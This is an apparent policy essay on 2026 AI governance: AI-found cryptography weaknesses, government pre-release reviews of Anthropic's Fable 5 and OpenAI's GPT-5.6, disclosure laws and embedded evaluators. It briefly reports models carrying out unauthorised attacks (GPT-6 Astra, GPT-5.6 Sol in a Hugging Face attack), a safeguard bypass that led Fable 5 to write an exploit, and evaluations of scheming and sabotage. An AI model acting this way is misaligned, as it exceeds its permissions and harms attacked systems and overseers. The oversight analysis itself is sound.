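Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography in use. The agencies that commented on 2 and 3 December gave rather different impressions of the danger.

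| Who spoke | On the danger | Advice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | With quantum computing, the discoveries pose "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Speed up the move to post-quantum algorithms immediately, for systems with classified information | Tsai |
| NSA and two other US cyber offices, jointly | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade quickly | Matishak and Martin |
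| UK National Cyber Security Centre | The warning adds to the case for moving sensitive and critical systems faster | For most users, a "measured approach" | Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* |
| NIST | Confident in its post-quantum standards; no comment on which older ones are affected | Speed up aggressively, and expect earlier retirement dates for old algorithms | Soghoian |

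These statements can all be true. A flaw may take years to become usable and still threaten secrets that must be kept for decades, which are the NSA's main concern. But none of the agencies said what the companies had found, and the timing misled people. Otto's report of 2 December connected the NSA's warning with the lattice papers, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. The papers raised a distant doubt about the new algorithms, while the warning was about older ones. Someone who confused them might have delayed the upgrade that the NSA was urging.

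Outsiders then tried to work out the rest. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, and suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred that an ordinary computer could probably attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used across the web. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

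Valsorda's inference is plausible but weakly supported. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't approve any of the listed methods for national security systems anyway, so their place on the list proves little. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws break them or only weaken them.

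### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request came weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA.

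VandeHei gives a similar account and includes Google, to a lesser extent, among the companies that reported fast progress. He writes that they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

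The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This does not settle the matter, because an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still believe that it was not slowing AI. The New York Times relied on unnamed people, and the companies have neither confirmed nor denied the request. Some request was probably made, since two news organisations reported much the same thing, but its exact terms remain uncertain.

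### What the companies' joint statement lets outsiders check

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

| What the companies said | What an outsider can check | What outsiders take on trust |
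|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | US and British officials confirm that there are discoveries | The mathematics, and whether the companies found the weaknesses separately |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | The NSA still tells people to adopt them | The reasons |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | US and British agencies agree | How close a usable attack is |
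| The lattice papers are unrelated | The papers are public | The comparison, which requires the secret findings |
| The companies reported the weaknesses promptly | The government says that companies disclosed discoveries | How long they took |
| They will move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027 | Which algorithms their public websites accept | What they use internally |
| They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security | Nothing | All of it |
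| They are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks | How their public models answer test requests | How their internal models behave |

The claims that matter most to the public are mainly in the right-hand column. Official support is some evidence for them, since the NSA employs many mathematicians who could check the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of the British agency, calling the discovery new and valid. But the NSA had briefed his agency, so his support is not fully independent of the NSA's.

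The companies could have made some of these claims easier to check without revealing an attack. They could have posted a hash of their full records, including the dates. That would have stopped them from changing the records without detection after 5 December, though it would not have proved when they made the discoveries. They could also have asked a panel like CIRG to examine the secret findings and publish a short opinion on how serious they were.

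### Research, disclosure and secrecy

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, treats careful disclosure and continued research as separate questions. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT. She thinks that anyone who finds a threat to systems in use should disclose it responsibly, particularly when defenders need time to prepare. But she opposes slowing the research. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.)

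The joint statement somewhat supports her last point. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third may well do the same. But both are leading AI developers, so a rival might first need a model as good as theirs.

The case for keeping an attack secret depends on how slowly people can replace the algorithm it targets. A published attack would be available to everyone at once, while many defenders would need years to respond. Even if the research is never published, spies could steal it. Finding better attacks on old algorithms would mostly help attackers. It may help defenders less than it seems, because they have already been advised to replace those algorithms as soon as possible.

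That argument doesn't apply to the new algorithms. If ML-KEM has a serious weakness, defenders need to know before they finish moving to it. A pause on all cryptography research would therefore be a mistake. A pause on developing attacks against algorithms that people are already replacing would be easier to defend, but it would still have a drawback, because organisations need to know how serious a flaw is before they decide how much disruption to accept.

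Soghoian is worried about that disruption. He writes that experts who know the details have promised secrecy, and everyone else is relying on scraps of information. He expects a panicked migration to cost far more than a planned one and to take important systems down. He also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it had. But the NSA has an interest in breaking codes as well as protecting them, which supports his view that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions.

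Keeping the attack methods secret was reasonable. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, because the NSA's guidance on what to replace inevitably gave attackers some idea of where to look. After that, naming the algorithms would probably have told capable attackers little, while sparing ordinary organisations a good deal of guesswork. If outsiders have guessed wrong, however, withholding the names still hides the affected algorithms from attackers.

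### AI-designed proteins and access on application

Biologists had dealt with a similar problem a year earlier. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins.

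Before publishing, the researchers spent months working privately with makers of screening software on an update. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The researchers then published the problem and the fix, and disclosed that the fix was incomplete, but kept the sensitive data and code out of the public paper.

Other scientists can request that material from IBBIS, a non-profit organisation that works on the safety of biological research. IBBIS asks who they are, where they work and why they need it, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. IBBIS can also make material public once it is no longer sensitive.

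By Shevlane and Dafoe's tests, this was an easier case than the cryptography findings. A partial remedy existed, and a small number of companies could adopt it within months. The remaining danger was largely in the data, which other researchers need to test their own screening tools. In cryptography, by contrast, most organisations can replace a weak algorithm without seeing the attack, and the attack may be short enough to explain in a few pages, so a single leak could reveal all of it.

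In cryptography, letting people apply for access to findings is useful mainly because it brings in more independent reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted access to their findings, but they did not say who could apply to see them or what would have to happen before they published them.

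## Working with governments before release

Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their cryptography findings with the US government for months before the public heard about them. Government bodies also examine some models before developers release them. After such a pre-release review, the government body may try to influence when the developer releases the model or who gets access first.

### What a review involves

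Government testers can use the model through the developer's service, or an agency can run a version inside a government system, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains. Testers need to try both the model and its safeguards to learn what it can do and how easily someone could misuse it. They also need help from people who built it. For the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

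In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to sign one.

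Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over which of them should evaluate models. The choice affects how much the public learns, since the department's CAISI had been publishing its findings and the NSA does most of its work in secret.

After a review, the government can tell the developer about faults, ask it to strengthen the safeguards or limit the release, and use what it learned to protect its own systems. Whether it can also forbid the release depends on the country's laws.

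### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set out the American arrangements. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks of hacking ability and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the heads of cybersecurity at the White House and the Department of Homeland Security.

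The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as press reports often say, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model could be dangerous in biology, or prone, like GPT-6.1 Astra, to unauthorised actions, and still not count as covered.

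Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can refuse to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in the article that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark that determines a model's status. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, but another preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take a model off the market. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

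### The suspension and return of Fable 5

| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both products for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for selected US organisations |
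| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both products |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on the Friday after the launch. It used export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. American rules can treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off access for everyone.

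The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

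Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the comparison.

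The government's best argument is that one bypass may mean that worse ones will follow. Officials could reasonably have wanted Anthropic to fix the safeguards before someone found a more dangerous technique. That would justify demanding an urgent repair, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw a product worldwide, especially as Anthropic had said at launch that it did not expect the safeguards to stop every jailbreak.

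Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. It still wanted the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe releases, used in a way that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Others worried about the precedent and the secrecy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users. In Congress, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal,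 described this as a pause while the government put the June order into effect. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that by August lawmakers were criticising the administration's whole approach to AI as "ad-hoc". CAISI's results on Fable 5 would have been the most useful evidence in the dispute, because they came from neither Anthropic nor the officials who issued the order.

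Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the shutdown is even harder to explain.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a shared industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's account does not separate what the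 government required from what the company offered, so other developers could learn little from it about what they would have to do in the same position.

### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model.

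The first group had 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. He also said OpenAI had told the government this was not its preferred long-term arrangement.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His comments are some evidence that the review was useful, though he had good reason to praise officials who would probably examine his next model.

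Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the outcome as a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Formally, the official had a point, since the administration had made a request and the June order did not authorise a licence. But Conner's description of the American system as de facto licensing fits these events better, because OpenAI was considering that request while a government order was keeping its main rival's best products offline.

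### What happened to the voluntary framework

The White House said it had finished its framework for evaluating AI models by the deadline at the start of August, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participating companies would get the details.

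The June order required secrecy for the benchmarks but not for the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. The AI Now Institute published criticism that the framework, judging from leaks, did not seem to address many of the main AI safety concerns.

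In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the review framework to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. The exemption for open-weight models reduces this disadvantage for now, but it does not help a small company with a closed model, or an open developer who wants to know what would end the exemption.

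The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and was still secret when Conner wrote in mid-October. It is also unclear when the framework began operating. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun submitting models through the programme.

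Meanwhile, the administration asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", his new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

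A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force had 120 days to report and told developers to disclose incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton also oversees the NSA, so the intelligence agencies now have a large part in both policy and testing.

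### Has the NSA been holding models back?

On 6 December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

He did not name the models, give dates or identify his sources. "Several" could mean Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were public at the time, or models the public has not heard of, which would be far more significant. He also attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may not have made those decisions.

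As Barrett presents it, the NSA's later denial concerned the requested pause in cryptography research, so it is little evidence about reviews of individual models. Officials probably do intervene privately in some cases, given the NSA's role under the June order and the way officials handled GPT-5.6, but how often is unknown. If the administration has rejected models outright, that also contradicts the White House official who said in July that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

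### Powers in Britain, the European Union and China

| | Before release | Power to stop or withdraw a model | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing; the NSA decides which models are covered | No general licence, but export controls can have the same effect | The June order, but not the framework or benchmarks |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | The institute has none | Some of the institute's methods and results |
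| European Union | Developers of the riskiest models must notify the European Commission and do their own tests | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The law and the procedure |
| China | Many public AI services need a security assessment and registration | The regulator can refuse registration | The rules and lists of registered services |

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation, because it cannot make them hand over a model or delay its release. It can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, and it can publish its findings. Its report that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models gave the public an independent view of a product already on sale. The main weakness of a voluntary system is that a company that dislikes such reports could stop offering early access.

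American policy could also reduce the institute's access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond. If the United Kingdom does not qualify, British testers may get American models later than they did with Fable 5, even though their work helps American developers find faults.

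The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training is finished. The Commission can test the model itself. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a developer that refuses to take corrective steps. The developer has a right to be heard before being fined and can challenge the fine in court. These rules give developers much better protection against arbitrary decisions than Anthropic had in June. But a dangerous model could be on sale before the Commission has finished examining it.

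China has the strongest control before launch. Under rules from 2023, a company needs a security assessment and registration before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice works much like a licence. The assessment is largely about what a chatbot might say, including on politics, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A government with strong power to block releases therefore may not look closely at hacking or biological weapons.

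### Expertise, secrecy and favouritism

Officials may know things a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency can learn which networks foreign hackers are targeting and what tools the hackers lack, and so judge whether a new model would help them. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and deal with an encryption crisis. Government testers also don't lose sales when a release is delayed.

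There is still little public evidence that these reviews make models safer. Altman said his company's review led to many changes. Anthropic's new classifier closed one bypass that the company considered minor, with some drawbacks for its users. The most valuable findings may be classified, but then outsiders have to trust that they exist. Britain's institute tests many of the same models and publishes results without releasing dangerous details, so expert review can be done with far less secrecy than the American system has.

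The NSA also has its own interests. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was using versions of Mythos to test American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency could therefore advise a developer to withhold a model from the public while continuing to use it itself. That may sometimes be right for national security, but the agency's interest in the model is a reason for someone outside the agency to check its advice.

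Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. Months before the Fable order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic then received an order, while OpenAI received a request. OpenAI had involved officials early and its model was not yet on sale, which could explain the difference. But without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether other factors played a part.

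A company may also have strong reasons not to complain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that the threat of another shutdown could interfere with the sale. Officials who help to pick early customers, as they did for GPT-5.6, can grant favours as well as impose penalties, so companies that want early access to the next model may be reluctant to criticise them.

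The delays were short. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public two weeks after its restrictions became known. Withdrawing a model already on sale does more damage than delaying its launch, because customers have started to rely on it. The June withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence, including parts of the NSA.

Foreign users had the least protection. The order excluded them because of their nationality, whatever they were using the model for. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, some of which run power, water and health systems. American officials answer to American voters, so they had little reason to give much weight to the harm a delay might do abroad.

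### What published reasons and an appeal would change

With a published procedure, developers would know in advance which models need a review, who decides, how long the review takes and what could lead to a restriction. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting part of such a procedure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

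By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since it seems to have been little more than an ordinary request to fix code. The government could still have disagreed with Anthropic about the overall danger, but both would have been addressing the same questions. Officials should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it will be used to judge, especially when deciding what score justifies withdrawing a model.

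If officials had been required to give written reasons, they would have had to explain why they needed to exclude every foreigner when they could have asked Anthropic to block one technique. They could publish a summary and put secret evidence in a classified annex for a judge and company staff with security clearance to read.

An appeal is useful only if it is quick. An emergency order could take effect immediately but expire after 14 days unless an independent panel upholds it. Under that rule, the Fable order would have expired on 26 June, the day the government began to relax it. Courts can already restrain some decisions of this kind. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

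The benchmarks could stay classified under such a system. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid being covered, and detailed hacking tests might give attackers ideas. These reasons don't justify hiding the timetable, the names of the officials responsible or the grounds for a restriction.

Formal rights would not be enough, because officials can get much of what they want by asking. OpenAI, for example, had no order to appeal. The government would also need to record its requests to delay or limit a model and publish them once the model is released. For models that are never released, it could report the number of interventions each year without naming the companies. Congress would then know whether VandeHei's "several models" were the three already in the news or a much larger group.

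## Writing the public record and letting outsiders check it

Governments publish few findings from their reviews of new models, so outsiders usually depend on what the developer publishes. The main document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, normally on the day of release. Every few months, some developers also publish a risk report that covers several models together, including how the developer's own staff use them.

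### What a useful record contains

| What to report | Details a reader needs | What happened when they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The model version, its tools, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on | People compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview |
| Results | The uncertainty, and the score that would have counted as dangerous | Nobody outside could check OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss was below "High" |
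| Safeguards | How often they miss harmful requests and block harmless ones | Anthropic announced fewer interruptions, which could mean better or looser filters |
| Known failures | What went wrong in tests, in public use and inside the company | Outsiders had no warning about the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face |
| Outside checks | Who checked, what they saw, who paid, who could edit the result | Readers cannot tell a thorough review from a brief one |
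| Omissions | What is missing and why | Rumours spread about Anthropic's unpublished cryptography results |

A developer can reach the right conclusion and still publish weak evidence for it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

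### Checking a card: GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July, is good to practise on because two outside groups published their own accounts of testing the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists what the group examined for the card: strategic deception, sabotage, and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend). METR's *Updates* dates the summary of its evaluation to 26 June, about two weeks before the public could use the model.

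| Type of claim | How a reader could check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public tests | Run the tests again through the API | OpenAI may have changed the model or its safeguards since |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Try some requests | OpenAI may suspend the account, and a few tries cannot rule out a rare failure |
| Findings by METR and Apollo | Compare the card with their own summaries | Whether they saw everything relevant |
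| Differences from earlier, unreleased versions | Read Apollo's comparison | Nobody else outside can test those versions |
| Behaviour inside OpenAI | Almost nothing | Whether the company's monitoring would catch a serious problem |

The last row matters most for this model, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that attack, which arose much earlier in development. Risks during internal use also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone doesn't examine those procedures.

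Anthropic published a full card for Mythos Preview in April although it did not release the model to the public. The card gave people some basis for judging the company's reasons for withholding the model. But only selected partners and a few official testers could run the model, so almost no reader could repeat the tests. Independent results, such as those from the UK AI Security Institute, are therefore more important for a restricted model than for a public one.

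### What the law requires

Until recently developers published cards and frameworks voluntarily. California's SB 53 was the first American law to require them.

| Law | When it applies | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million per violation |
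| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

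All three also require developers to report serious incidents to officials.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their frameworks and follow them. By the day they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. "Deploy" includes giving outsiders a model to use, so the law probably required a report on Mythos Preview even though the public could not buy it.

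The rule on redactions is one of the law's better features. A developer that removes something has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it defines that risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by saying that nobody independent checked its work. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just exceeds the revenue threshold.

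In Europe, the regulator gets more information than the public does. Under the code of practice, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the model and publishes a summary only if that would help people assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the AI Act. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

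### How well do developers comply?

The broadest measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, including where its training data came from, how it tests for risks and how people use its model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025.

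The 2025 edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and what happens once people start using their models. The fall from 2024 happened partly because the researchers introduced harder questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Index gives credit for disclosing information, not for its accuracy, so a high score does not show that a company's safety claims are true.

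Cards have also come out late or not at all. In 2025 Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and xAI published the card for Grok 4 more than a month after release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. No law set a deadline then, but SB 53 now sets one for models that are large enough.

Deciding whether a company has followed its own framework is harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Since SB 53 holds a company to rules it wrote itself, a company with vague rules is less likely to break them. Regulators would need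 to challenge unclear frameworks before a dispute starts.

### Outside assessors

An outside assessor is an organisation independent of the developer that has access to check the developer's models or claims. Until this autumn, most assessors worked from documents the company chose to share, or tested a model shortly before its release. They are now starting to work inside the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let assessors see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six have desks and equipment at the company, and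 that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto their reports.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was agreed before the announcement and published five days after it. The review disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part, though it did neither. Readers of a favourable review need to know that the company had that power, because unfavourable ones might never have appeared.

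On 12 September, Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
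| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and later its monitoring of models | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

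NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the arrangement as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledged that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from that promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than assessment.

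The limit on Transluce is serious because the strongest models are often available only to staff, and the public will learn nothing about them from its report. However, Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see them. It can also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential, and OpenAI cannot redact its findings merely because they are unfavourable.

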